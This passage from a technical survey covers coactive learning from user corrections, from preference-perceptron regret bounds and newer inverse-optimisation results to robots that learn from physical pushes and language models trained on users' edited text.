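The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were unchanged because the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing, and a learner can easily detect and leave out these cases. A bad ranking makes good results harder to find but is also easier to improve, and the pattern held when the experimenters secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the top ten.

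The study is small, but both the clicks and the judgments came from people. It supports the basic assumption that users' behaviour contains more improvements than mistakes. It doesn't establish a value of α for real users, and the students were answering set questions, which may have made them search more carefully than people usually do.

### Experiments with simulated users

The learning experiments used simulated users. One experiment drew on Yahoo data in which human assessors had rated web pages for relevance to a query. Shivaswamy and Joachims fitted a weight vector to these ratings and treated it as the user's true preferences. The simulated user went down the system's ranking until it found five pages that would close at least a fraction α of the gap if moved to the top.

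Regret was higher at α = 0.1 than at α = 1, but by much less than the tenfold increase in the bound. The simulated user stopped at the first five pages that met the requirement, and these often exceeded it by a wide margin. α describes the least helpful edit the model allows, so a user with a low α can still be quite helpful most of the time.

A second experiment, using about a million film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens, removed this advantage by having the program always return the *worst* film that still satisfied the α condition. The system recommended 1,500 films in succession to each simulated user. The average regret fell towards zero for every α, and faster for higher values. A moderate α was enough to reduce it substantially within tens of recommendations.

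The experimenters also tried feedback that didn't fit the linear model. In the web-search version, the program moved the five pages with the highest human ratings to the top. No set of weights could reproduce these ratings exactly, so regret settled above zero, as the slack term predicts. For most of the run, the perceptron still did better than a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that they retrained each time the data grew by 10%. The perceptron took about 30 minutes and the support vector machine about 20 hours. In the film version, the user returned a film rated one star higher, and the perceptron again did better.

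### Noisy and biased users

*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (Raman, Joachims and colleagues, 2013) reports that the earlier coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective with real users when the feedback contains a lot of noise and bias.

The α-informative condition helps to explain why noise does more harm over time. When the assistant's draft for Lena is 6 below the best email, closing a third of the gap gains 2, and a careless change that loses 0.5 hardly matters. Once the drafts are only 0.6 below the best, closing a third of the gap gains 0.2, which is less than the same careless change loses. The learner adds both differences to its weights at full strength, so a good system can drift away from what the user wants.

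Clicks are also biased, because people tend to click on results near the top of a page, whatever their quality. If a search engine always shows page A above page B, it can't determine whether users click on A because they prefer it or because it comes first. Raman and colleagues add a little exploration by perturbing the rankings slightly before showing them. If A still gets more clicks when it appears below B, its position can't be the reason. They prove regret bounds for this method, and it substantially outperformed existing methods in a study with users of a live search engine.

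Another response is to trust edits less. *POLAR* (2022), a set of preference-learning algorithms for robotics, treats a user's suggestion as a noisy comparison with the system's action and recommends assuming more noise in suggestions than in ordinary comparisons.

### Users who make only small changes

The model also assumes that the system can find the output with the highest score under its own weights, which is impossible for many tasks. A delivery company that wants the cheapest route through 20 towns can't check every sequence of towns, so its software returns a good route instead. A planner who looks at that route won't find the cheapest one either, but she may notice two roads worth swapping.

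*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) adapts the model to such tasks. The expert makes a series of small changes, each of which raises the utility by at least κ, and stops when no further change is worth the effort. The number of changes is the expert's *cost*, $C_t$. The learner tries to reduce this cost instead of regret, which makes sense if the aim is to save the expert's time.

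The first step of the proof may not hold when the search is incomplete, because the expert may return a route that the learner's weights already rank above the one it presented. The change then shows that the software failed to find the route, not that the weights are wrong, and adding the difference can make the weights grow too fast. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest looking back through the expert's changes and learning from the last version that the weights still rank below the original.

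They compare the ordinary perceptron with a *cost-sensitive* one, which multiplies each update by the number of changes. A route that took six changes to fix then counts six times as much as one that took a single change. The same steps as before lead to

$$\kappa\sum_t C_t^2\;\le\;2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t C_t^2}$$

and therefore $\sum_t C_t^2\le 4R^2\lVert w_*\rVert^2/\kappa^2$. The number of rounds has disappeared, so there is a limit to how many changes the expert will ever have to make. With $R=\lVert w_*\rVert=1$ and κ = 0.1, the limit is 400. For the ordinary perceptron the guarantee is $20\sqrt T$, or 2,000 changes over 10,000 rounds. Both figures assume an expert who never errs.

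The experts in the experiments were programs. The cost-sensitive perceptron needed the fewest corrections in a path-planning task and in planning a round trip through 20 points. When four travellers shared 40 points, it was clearly the best if the expert used a feature unavailable to the learner, but the worst if the learner had all the features. On the Yahoo rankings, it came second to the ordinary perceptron.

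The likely cause is that the first few outputs need many changes, which produce large jumps in the weights that later, smaller corrections take a long time to undo. When Goetschalckx and colleagues capped the expert's effort at between 5 and 15 changes per ranking, the cost-sensitive version almost caught up. How much a user changes is therefore a useful signal, but a few heavily edited outputs shouldn't dominate the learning.

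### Features that the learner lacks

All these guarantees depend on φ. If Lena cares about something the assistant doesn't measure, no set of weights can represent what she wants. She may not realise she cares about it until she sees a draft that gets it wrong.

In *Coactive Critiquing*, Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017) let the system ask the user why she made a change. Explanations take effort, so it doesn't ask every time. After each edit, it checks whether any set of weights would rank every improved output above the one it replaced. If none would, a feature is probably missing, so the system asks for an explanation.

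Suppose Lena adds a reason to an email to Ms Okafor and later deletes a reason from an email to a new client. The differences are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The first requires a positive weight on reasons and the second a negative one, so the assistant asks why. Lena answers that she explains delays only to people she knows. The system adds a fourth feature, which is 1 when the email gives a reason to someone she knows. Its initial weight is zero. A weight of −1 for reasons in general and 2 for the new feature would now fit both edits.

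The regret bound for this method adds a term $\eta_t$ to each round's slack $\xi_t$. This term is the part of the user's improvement that comes from features the learner doesn't yet have. If the user names the feature that mattered most, she removes the largest part of $\eta_t$.

Teso and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated users. In an artificial task with 50 relevant features, it started with two and had to acquire the rest by asking. The median user's loss reached zero after 41 rounds, when the system had about 30 features. A perceptron with all 50 features from the beginning needed 11 rounds, but one with a fixed 80% of them never reached zero. The second task was planning trips between ten cities in northern Italy. After 50 rounds, the method did about as well as a perceptron with 60% of the features, although the method had roughly 20 features and the perceptron had 75.

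The simulated users could always name a feature that had contributed to the improvement, and were more likely to name an important one. Real people may give a reason that sounds plausible but had little to do with the change. Teso and colleagues also assume an interface that converts an answer like Lena's into a formal feature. A user who makes mistakes can contradict herself even when no feature is missing, and the system might then ask for an explanation after every edit. Teso and colleagues didn't see this in their experiments.

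### Stronger guarantees from recent theory

Since 2025, theorists have made rapid progress on a closely related problem, *online inverse linear optimisation*. In each round, the system recommends one option from a set, then sees which one the user chooses. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a junior doctor who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees what the senior doctor picks. Theorists usually assume that the user chooses the best option, so the problem corresponds to coactive learning with α = 1.

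Theorists in this field measure total regret, which is the average regret multiplied by the number of rounds, *T*. For the preference perceptron with $R=\lVert w_*\rVert=1$ and perfect feedback, the total can grow as $2\sqrt T$. The newer results assume a fixed number of features, *d*, which rules out the lower-bound example, where new features keep appearing. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) achieved total regret of order *d* log *T* with an algorithm whose updates don't become slower over time.

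Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, then obtained the same order with something close to the preference perceptron. The learner still adds up the differences between the user's choices and its own, but it multiplies the sum by the inverse of a matrix that records which features have changed before:

$$w_t=\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\Delta_s\Delta_s^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{s<t}\Delta_s$$

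Here λ is a small constant and *I* is the identity matrix. If Lena has corrected dates fifty times and a greeting once, the ordinary perceptron may give dates fifty times the weight. The matrix reduces the influence of directions that have come up often, so a rare correction counts for more.

In August 2026, Dewasurendra's *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* gave a bound on total regret of order *d*, regardless of the number of rounds. Sakaue's *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) reduced this to order √*d*, which is the best possible, but with a constant of about two million and no proof that the algorithm runs in a reasonable time. Gupta and colleagues then gave an efficient algorithm whose total regret stays below 13√*d* over any number of rounds. It keeps a matrix like Sakaue's, but deletes an entry once the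 learner's estimate has moved far from where it was when the entry was made, so that old corrections don't limit the effect of new ones.

Their proof also works for imperfect edits. The user's choice only has to be at least as good as the system's recommendation, in which case the bound limits the total improvement that she makes. If her feedback is strictly α-informative, dividing by α turns this into a limit on regret. The number of rounds that guarantees an average regret of 0.1 can then be compared with the earlier figures:

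| α | Preference perceptron | Gupta and colleagues, with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 13,000 |

The new bound is better for unhelpful users, because it grows with 1/α instead of 1/α². It is also better for low regret targets, since reaching an average regret of 0.01 with perfect feedback takes 13,000 rounds instead of 40,000. But the perceptron's bound doesn't depend on the number of features. With a million features, which is plausible for text, the new method's 1,300 rounds become 130,000, while the perceptron's 400 stay the same. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and either algorithm may learn much faster in practice.

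A system with small total regret can still make tiny mistakes indefinitely. Kitaoka's *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) shows that the number of mistakes is finite if the options consist of whole numbers with a fixed limit and each set contains a single best option. Lena's three features are whole numbers.

Users who sometimes choose something worse than the recommendation remain harder to handle. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) defines $D_T$ as the total amount by which the user's choices fall short of the best ones. It bounds the system's total loss relative to the user's choices by order $\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt{D_T}$, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $D_T$. If the user falls short by the same small amount every time, $D_T$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the bound again grows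 with $\sqrt T$. The bound also compares the system only with what the user chose. Proving that the system surpasses the user, as the assistant surpassed Lena after her first edit, requires something like the α-informative condition, which links the size of the user's improvements to the distance from the best output.

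## Physical corrections to a robot's motion

A robot arm is bringing a woman a mug of coffee. The arm is holding the mug high enough that it would break if it slipped, so she pushes the arm down to a height she prefers. Like Lena's edit, her push replaces part of what the system was doing with something better. But the task is still under way, so a robot that learns quickly enough can change how it carries the mug for the rest of the trip.

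### A robot that yields and then returns

Most robots that people can safely touch use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. If *q* is the arm's current position and $q_r$ the planned one, the motors apply

$$u_r=K(q_r-q)+B(\dot q_r-\dot q)$$

where the dots denote velocities, *K* is the stiffness of the spring and *B* the strength of the damper. The arm gives way under the person's hand and pulls back harder the further she moves it. The planned path doesn't change, though, so when she lets go, the arm rises to its old height and she has to push it down again.

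Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that such a robot wastes information. People usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong objective. Their robot keeps the spring but uses each push to replan the whole path from start to goal. If it planned from the arm's current position instead, the person would feel no resistance and couldn't tell whether she still needed to correct it.

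### From a push to a new plan

The robot chooses its path with a weighted sum of features, like the one in coactive learning. In this example, the features are the mug's height above the table, its tilt and the length of the path. If Φ(ξ) adds up the features over all the positions on a path ξ, the reward is

$$R(\xi;\theta)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

The person's weights θ are hidden, so the robot plans the path $\xi_r$ that is best under its own estimate $\hat\theta$.

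A push changes the arm's position at one moment, whereas the reward depends on the whole path. The robot therefore has to guess which path the person had in mind, and does so by spreading the push along the plan:

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U_h$$

$U_h$ contains the force of the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times, and μ determines how far the path bends. The matrix *A* links each point to its neighbours, so pushing one point moves those around it too, while the two ends of the path stay in place. With the version of *A* that Losey and colleagues used, the effect shrinks steadily with distance from the push. If the plan has five points at a height of 40 cm and the push lowers the middle one by 20 cm, the new heights are 40, 30, 20, 30 and 40 cm.

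The robot then compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1}=\hat\theta^{\,t}+\eta\bigl(\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\bigr)$$

Here η is the step size. The five heights add up to 2.0 metres on the old path and 1.6 metres on the bent one, a difference of −0.4. With η = 0.5 and an initial weight of 0, the new weight on height is −0.2. The robot now penalizes height and plans a lower path for the rest of the trip, not only near the push.

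This is the preference perceptron's update with a step size added and the bent path as the improved output. Losey and colleagues arrive at it from the Boltzmann choice model. They assume that the person prefers paths with a high reward that stay close to the robot's plan, and they look for the weights that best explain her pushes. After some approximations, the robot has to maximise

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\bigl(R(\xi_h^\tau;\theta)-R(\xi_r^\tau;\theta)\bigr)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta^{\,0}\rVert^2$$

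The last term penalises weights that are far from the initial estimate $\hat\theta^{\,0}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. A designer who chooses a large step size therefore expresses little confidence in the robot's original objective.

A simpler robot could adopt the bent path as its new plan without changing its weights. Losey and colleagues simulated this with a program that corrected the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. The simpler robot changed its path only locally, and the program had to keep correcting it. The learning robot followed the preferred path on its own after four corrections. Learned weights also apply in places where nobody has pushed the robot, so a robot pushed away from one obstacle will keep its distance from the next.

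### Ten people and two robots

Losey and colleagues then asked ten people to correct a real seven-joint arm, which either learned from their pushes or only yielded to them. In one task the arm carried a cup at an angle, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each participant tried every task twice with each version of the robot. The experimenters chose the objective and showed participants the path they wanted, because they could not observe participants' own preferences. The study therefore measures how well people can convey a target they have just seen.

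People pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned, and its motion was closer to the target. All three differences were highly significant. Participants rated how well the robot understood them on a seven-point scale, giving the learning robot an average of 5.1 and the yielding one 1.7. For collaboration, the averages were 4.8 and 1.8.

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that a hard push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode". A spring always responds to a push in the same way, but a robot that replans may change parts of its motion that the person wasn't trying to correct. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and other users might find these changes more confusing.

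### Changes that the person didn't intend

It is hard to change only one thing about the motion of an arm with seven joints. Suppose the push that lowers the mug also tilts it, and the robot already has a weight of −0.3 on tilt, which keeps the coffee from spilling.

| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | 0 | −0.3 |
| Change in the feature | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| New weight if the robot updates every feature | −0.2 | −0.2 |
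| New weight if it updates only one | −0.2 | −0.3 |

If the robot updates every feature, it treats the tilt as deliberate and gives less weight to avoiding spills. The person must then push the robot again to reverse that change.

Losey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the person wants to change one feature at a time. Ideally, the robot would calculate how adjusting each weight separately would change its best path, then pick the feature whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then only has to find the feature that changed most. The features need comparable scales, or the choice would depend on whether the designer measured height in metres or centimetres.

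In a simulation, a program pushed the robot to lower the cup, but its pushes also tended to move the cup towards the simulated person's body. The program had to intervene in an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every feature and 3.56 when the robot updated one. When the pushes were precise, the two methods performed identically.

Twelve people then tried both methods on the real arm. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other the cup's angle was wrong too. The experimenters told participants how the robot would interpret their pushes. When both features were wrong, the robot learned a more accurate objective by updating one feature at a time. When only the height was wrong, updating one feature at a time protected the cup's already correct angle, but the robot learned the height less accurately than when it updated everything. This is probably because some pushes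 tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot learned nothing about height from them.

In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants said they had less to undo. It did not significantly change how hard or how long they pushed. The method is most useful when the objective has several faults that the person can fix in turn. If the person deliberately fixes two at once, the robot ignores one of them.

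### Correcting the plan before the robot moves

An untrained robot may plan something dangerous, such as swinging a knife past a customer. In an earlier system, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, let users watch each planned path in a simulator first. They worked with two robots, Baxter at a grocery checkout and PR2 in a household, and offered three ways of improving a path:

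- *Re-ranking.* The user looks through the robot's best paths on a tablet and taps the first one that is better than the robot's top choice.
- *Zero-G.* The motors cancel the arm's weight, and the user moves it by hand to correct one point on the path.
- *Interactive.* The user drags a point on the path with a cursor. PR2 needed this option because it has no weightless mode.

Re-ranking is really a comparison, so it can't help when every path on the list is bad, whereas moving a point can.

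The learning algorithm, the *trajectory preference perceptron*, is the preference perceptron with features suited to moving objects. A designer labels each object as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, and the robot learns weights for pairs of labels. A user who moves a glass of water away from a laptop also teaches the robot something about carrying other liquids near other electronic devices. Another 75 features describe the arm's posture, the tilt and shaking of the object, and its distance from nearby surfaces.

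Jain and colleagues evaluated the algorithm on 35 household tasks and 16 checkout tasks, using 3,400 paths that experts had rated from 1 to 5. One of their measures divides the rating of the robot's first choice by the best available rating, so a perfect choice scores 1. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, the algorithm scored 0.89 at the checkout and 0.85 in the household. Hand-written rules scored 0.57 and 0.44. A method that treated each correction as the best possible path scored 0.45 and 0.54. Users' corrections were better than the robot's plans but not ideal, so as they accumulated, this method had to fit contradictory examples. The result is good evidence for the cautious reading that a correction is only an improvement.

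Seven undergraduates who were not involved in the project also trained the robots, five on Baxter and two on PR2. They worked through ten tasks, correcting each path until they were satisfied. On average, they needed about three re-rankings and two manual corrections per task, and those using Baxter took 5.5 minutes. After about five corrections, they rated the robot's paths higher than those of a system trained directly on the expert ratings.

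Jain and colleagues suggest that re-ranking is the easier kind of feedback because people used it more. They also found that people corrected points by hand more often on difficult tasks, where small errors mattered. No participant gave a full demonstration, so the study can't show how much time corrections save compared with demonstrating the whole task.

### Several pushes that belong together

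All these methods learn from each correction separately, which can mislead the robot when a person has to make something worse before she can fix it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag somewhere else, but she can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm towards the other and squeezes the bag, and her second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that considers the first push on its own infers that crushing the groceries is acceptable to her.

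If the robot waits to learn from only the final path, it can't improve during the task. That path also may never satisfy all her wishes at once, since the bag is the right shape in some places and far enough from obstacles in others.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. After *K* pushes $a_1,\dots,a_K$, which bend the path into $\xi_h^1,\dots,\xi_h^K$, the score under a candidate objective θ is

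$$D(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\delta^{K-i}R(\xi_h^i;\theta)-c\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert a_i\rVert^2$$

The first sum rewards good intermediate paths as well as a good final one, and δ controls how much the earlier paths count. The second subtracts the person's effort. The robot compares this score with $D_K^*(\theta)$, the best score anyone with that objective could have achieved in *K* pushes. The probability of the sequence is approximately proportional to $\exp\bigl(D(\theta)-D_K^*(\theta)\bigr)$.

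This comparison explains the second push. Someone who didn't care about the bag's shape would have had no reason to restore it, so her pushes would score well below the best possible. For someone who did care, squeezing the bag briefly and then restoring it is about the best she can do with one arm at a time. Finding the best possible sequence of pushes is slow because the computer has to choose when and how to push. Li and colleagues do this in advance for each candidate objective, so the robot only has to score the actual pushes during the task.

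In a test, nine people each corrected a pair of real robot arms five times. The robot had to infer which of three objectives the experimenters had assigned.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% |
| Final path only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so learning from each push separately was no better than chance here. The task was especially hard for that method because every participant had to disturb the bag to move it.

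In a browser game with 15 participants, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections when participants had one robot to correct, but much less informative when they had two. The order of corrections therefore seems to matter most when a person can't fix everything at once. However, the game had only three candidate objectives, and participants knew which one to convey.

### When the robot has no feature for the correction

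The robot in these studies always had a feature for whatever the person wanted to change. Suppose a robot has features only for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, and someone pushes the cup away from her body. The push will almost certainly change one of those three features too, perhaps by bringing the cup closer to the table. The robot then updates that feature's weight and learns something she didn't mean to teach it.

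Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the rationality coefficient β to detect this. Instead of relying on a fixed guess, the robot estimates β together with the weights:

$$b'(\theta,\beta)\propto P(u_h\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

where *b* is its belief before the human input $u_h$ and *b′* its belief afterwards. If some set of weights makes the input look sensible, the robot gives that set a high β. If the input looks random under every set of weights, β is low throughout, and the robot can conclude that its features are inadequate. Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the predictions as doubling β, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector to make the values of β comparable.

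Full demonstrations illustrate the method. When a program demonstrated a perfect path close to the table, the robot found the right weights with the highest β. When a person demonstrated the same behavior less precisely, the robot found the right weights with a moderately high β. When the program demonstrated a perfect path that avoided the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

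A robot with low confidence can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the correction. Ignoring it is safer than learning something false, but the person will probably have to push again. A low β can reveal a problem after a single correction, whereas coactive critiquing needs at least two corrections that contradict each other.

The method can also miss a problem when a person pushes the robot for a reason its known features don't cover, but those features happen to explain the push well. Bobu and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the robot gains features, because it can then explain almost any single push. Only further corrections in different situations would reveal the mistake.

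### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects it lacks a feature still has to learn it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose that the person teach the feature through movements they call *feature traces*. This is more direct than having the robot try to infer the feature from demonstrations of the whole task. For each trace, the person places the arm where the feature is strongest, for example right above the laptop, and moves it to where the feature no longer matters. She repeats this a few times in different directions.

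A trace is a sequence of positions along which the feature should steadily decrease, so each position should have a higher value than every later one. The traces in the robot experiments had 39 positions on average, which gives 741 ordered pairs per trace. Ten such traces provide 7,410 pairs, plus 90 more for training the network to give all the starting points similar values, and all the end points too. The pairs overlap heavily, so they contain less information than their number suggests, but they are enough to train a small neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss. The robot adds the network's output to its features with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain to update that weight.

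Bobu and colleagues compared learning from traces with learning from full demonstrations, using a real robot arm and data from someone who knew the algorithm. Traces led to a more accurate reward in all three tasks, whatever the amount of data. Adding more traces improved the reward further, while adding more demonstrations didn't consistently help. A demonstration shows only a compromise between everything the person cares about, whereas a trace isolates one concern and includes bad positions that a good demonstration would avoid.

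In a second test, 12 people taught three features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. The robot then used an expert's corrections to combine these features into a reward. This reward was still better than one learned from an expert's full demonstrations.

However, the experimenters told participants which features to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away may not know exactly what bothered her, or how to trace a feature such as comfort. All 12 participants also had technical backgrounds. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before starting work. People teach every feature with traces, one at a time, and then show the robot how to combine them.

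### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a feature trace can be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, dragging the arm away from one also drags it away from the other, so the robot can't tell which object the person is worried about. Moving the arm alone also can't express preferences that don't involve the arm, such as keeping a cup and a laptop apart on the table.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person edit the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she moves the laptop, in virtual or augmented reality, until she finds the motion acceptable. The arm's path, speed and posture and the cup's position all stay the same, so the motion can only have become acceptable because the laptop moved.

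The learner also needs a suitable description of the scene. The original feature-trace method uses the arm's state and the coordinates of the objects. Ngui and colleagues designed a *relational model*, which describes each object by its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop left then changes the model's input in the same way as moving the hand right, so the model can learn from both kinds of trace. They also tested two versions of a *graph model*, a neural network that learns which relationships matter, including those between objects.

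In a test of the ambiguous case, the models were trained on a scene with a laptop beside a harmless cup, and the laptop was then moved. After training on traces of the arm, every model still avoided the area where the two objects had originally been. After training on traces in which the laptop moved, the relational model learned to avoid roughly the right area around the laptop. The graph models avoided too large an area, and the original method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

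The graph models did better when the correct behaviour depended on an object's properties. Here the robot had to avoid the laptop while carrying an open cup, but not a closed one. The models trained on arm movements with each cup, along with a label indicating that the person had no preference when the cup was closed. Both graph models learned almost perfectly to ignore the laptop in that case.

These results show that the method can work with well-chosen examples. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, ran only five random seeds for each number of traces, and specified the objects' properties by hand. They haven't yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether people would think to move the laptop instead of pushing the arm. An untrained user might also move the cup out of the way at the same time, which would bring back the ambiguity the method is meant to remove.

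## Edited text as an example, a preference and a cost

When a person pushes a robot's arm, the robot has to infer which path she had in mind. Lena's edit is already a complete email, so a writing assistant doesn't have to infer what she intended. The software can log her request *x*, the assistant's draft *y* and her edited version *y′*. Misra and colleagues show that a learner can use this one log entry in three ways. It can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer it to the draft, or treat the amount of editing as a cost to reduce.

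Treating edited text as a cost requires an *edit cost*, a number that is zero when the user changes nothing and rises with the amount changed. Misra and colleagues follow Gao and colleagues in using the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They count these changes in words and punctuation marks, and divide the total by the length of the draft.

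Lena's partial edit deleted a seven-word pleasantry and changed "by a few days" to "until Tuesday". The second change takes two substitutions and two deletions. Ignoring punctuation, she made 11 changes to a 34-word draft, so the edit cost is 0.32. Her full rewrite of the same draft takes at least 31 changes, for an edit cost of 0.91. The draft was equally poor both times, so the edit cost depends on how much time she had as well as on the quality of the text.

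### Three objectives for one log entry

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the edited texts as examples. The learner maximises the average log-probability of the *n* edited texts in the log. Misra and colleagues denote this average by $\ell_{\text{SUP}}(\pi)$.

To learn a preference, they use DPO, with the edited text as the preferred output and the draft as the rejected one. If $r_\pi(x,y)$ stands for $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is higher the more the policy favours a text compared with the reference model, the learner maximises

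$$\ell_{\text{PREF}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i\log\sigma\bigl(r_\pi(x_i,y_i')-r_\pi(x_i,y_i)\bigr)$$

Learning from the cost takes two stages. Lena might edit the same draft more heavily on another day, so each logged cost $c_i$ is one sample of an average, the expected edit cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The learner first fits a model of this average to the log:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\bigr)^2$$

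It then trains a policy by reinforcement learning to minimise the average of

$$\bar f(x,y)+r_\pi(x,y)$$

over the logged contexts and the texts that the policy itself writes for them. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the first, $\bar f$ is a deliberately pessimistic version of the fitted model. For each text, it gives the highest cost that any model consistent with the log would predict. Without this caution, the policy could drift towards strange texts whose cost the fitted model happens to underestimate.

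The cost objective reduces Lena's edit to a score and doesn't use the words she wrote. The learner sees that the draft needed 11 changes, but not which ones, so it has to find better emails by trial and error. The preference objective uses her words and assumes only that they are better than the draft, as coactive learning does.

### From coactive learning to language models

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extend coactive learning to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. The preference perceptron's guarantee requires utility to be a weighted sum of known features, which is unrealistic for text. They replace the perceptron with any *pairwise learner*, a program that takes pairs of texts with the better one in each pair marked and returns a scoring function *h*.

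The learner's loss on a pair of texts is the utility of the text that *h* ranks lower minus the utility of the text that it ranks higher. If *h* ranks Lena's draft, with utility 4, above her partial edit, with utility 6, the loss is 2. If it ranks them correctly, the loss is −2. Ranking two texts in the wrong order adds little loss when their utilities are nearly equal.

Suppose that the system always presents the text with the highest score under its current *h*. It must then have ranked its own draft at least as high as the text that the user returned. The loss on this pair therefore equals the utility that the user added, and over *T* rounds the learner's total loss $\bar\Delta_T$ equals the total improvement. If the user's feedback is α-informative with slack $\xi_t$, the average regret satisfies

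$$\mathrm{REG}_T\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{\bar\Delta_T}{\alpha T}$$

Learning from edits thus reduces to the more familiar problem of learning to rank pairs. If the learner's total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the second term goes to zero. For the perceptron, the total loss is at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt T$, which gives the earlier bound. Tucker and colleagues don't expect a comparable formula for neural networks, so their theorem can't predict how many edits a language model needs.

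Their algorithm, *CoRLL*, repeats three operations:

1. Sample *k* drafts from the current policy and present the one with the highest $r_\pi$, the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to a text.
2. Receive the user's improved text.
3. Add the pair to the data, and take one DPO training step for each batch of pairs, typically 64.

Sampling replaces the search for the highest-scoring text because no program can check every possible email. Sampling sometimes produces a draft that the model already ranks below the user's version, so the edit teaches the model little. In small experiments, raising *k* from 1 to 3 clearly helped, while larger values added little. Tucker and colleagues used *k* = 1 in their large experiments to save computation.

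### A simulated expert who writes and judges

Tucker and colleagues considered it too expensive to collect feedback from people, so a program supplied all of it. For each task, they trained an expert model with DPO and defined the true utility as the expert's implicit reward. The expert then produced improved texts in two ways:

- *Whole texts.* The expert wrote five texts, and the simulator returned the worst one that still beat the draft.
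- *Edits.* The simulator cut off the last few tokens of the draft (words or pieces of words), and the expert wrote that part again, once.

A model with 7 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts from an expert's edits to the last 5 or 10 tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters learned to answer an assistant's questions from edits to the last 10 or 20. The reward rose in every case. Tucker and colleagues expect larger gains from real users' edits, because users would fix the worst words instead of the last ones.

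They also trained models on comparisons, using the same DPO procedure. The learner generated two texts, and the simulator always marked the one with the higher utility. GPT-4 then compared the outputs of each trained model with those of the untrained one.

| Task | Win rate after training on improved texts | Win rate after training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Assistant | 0.59 | 0.54 |

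These win rates are for whole texts by the expert. Tucker and colleagues don't give win rates for edits to the last tokens, so the table supports using improved texts in general more than it supports using small edits.

The experimenters also tested noisy feedback. As the learner improved, the expert more often failed to beat its drafts, and the simulator then returned the expert's best attempt anyway. The share of wrongly ordered pairs rose above 35% in summarisation and above 45% in the assistant task, yet the win rates for whole texts stayed at 0.67 and 0.59. In a smaller experiment, they had the simulator insert wrong pairs while a model with 124 million parameters learned to write positive film reviews. The model kept improving with about 40% of the preferences mislabelled.

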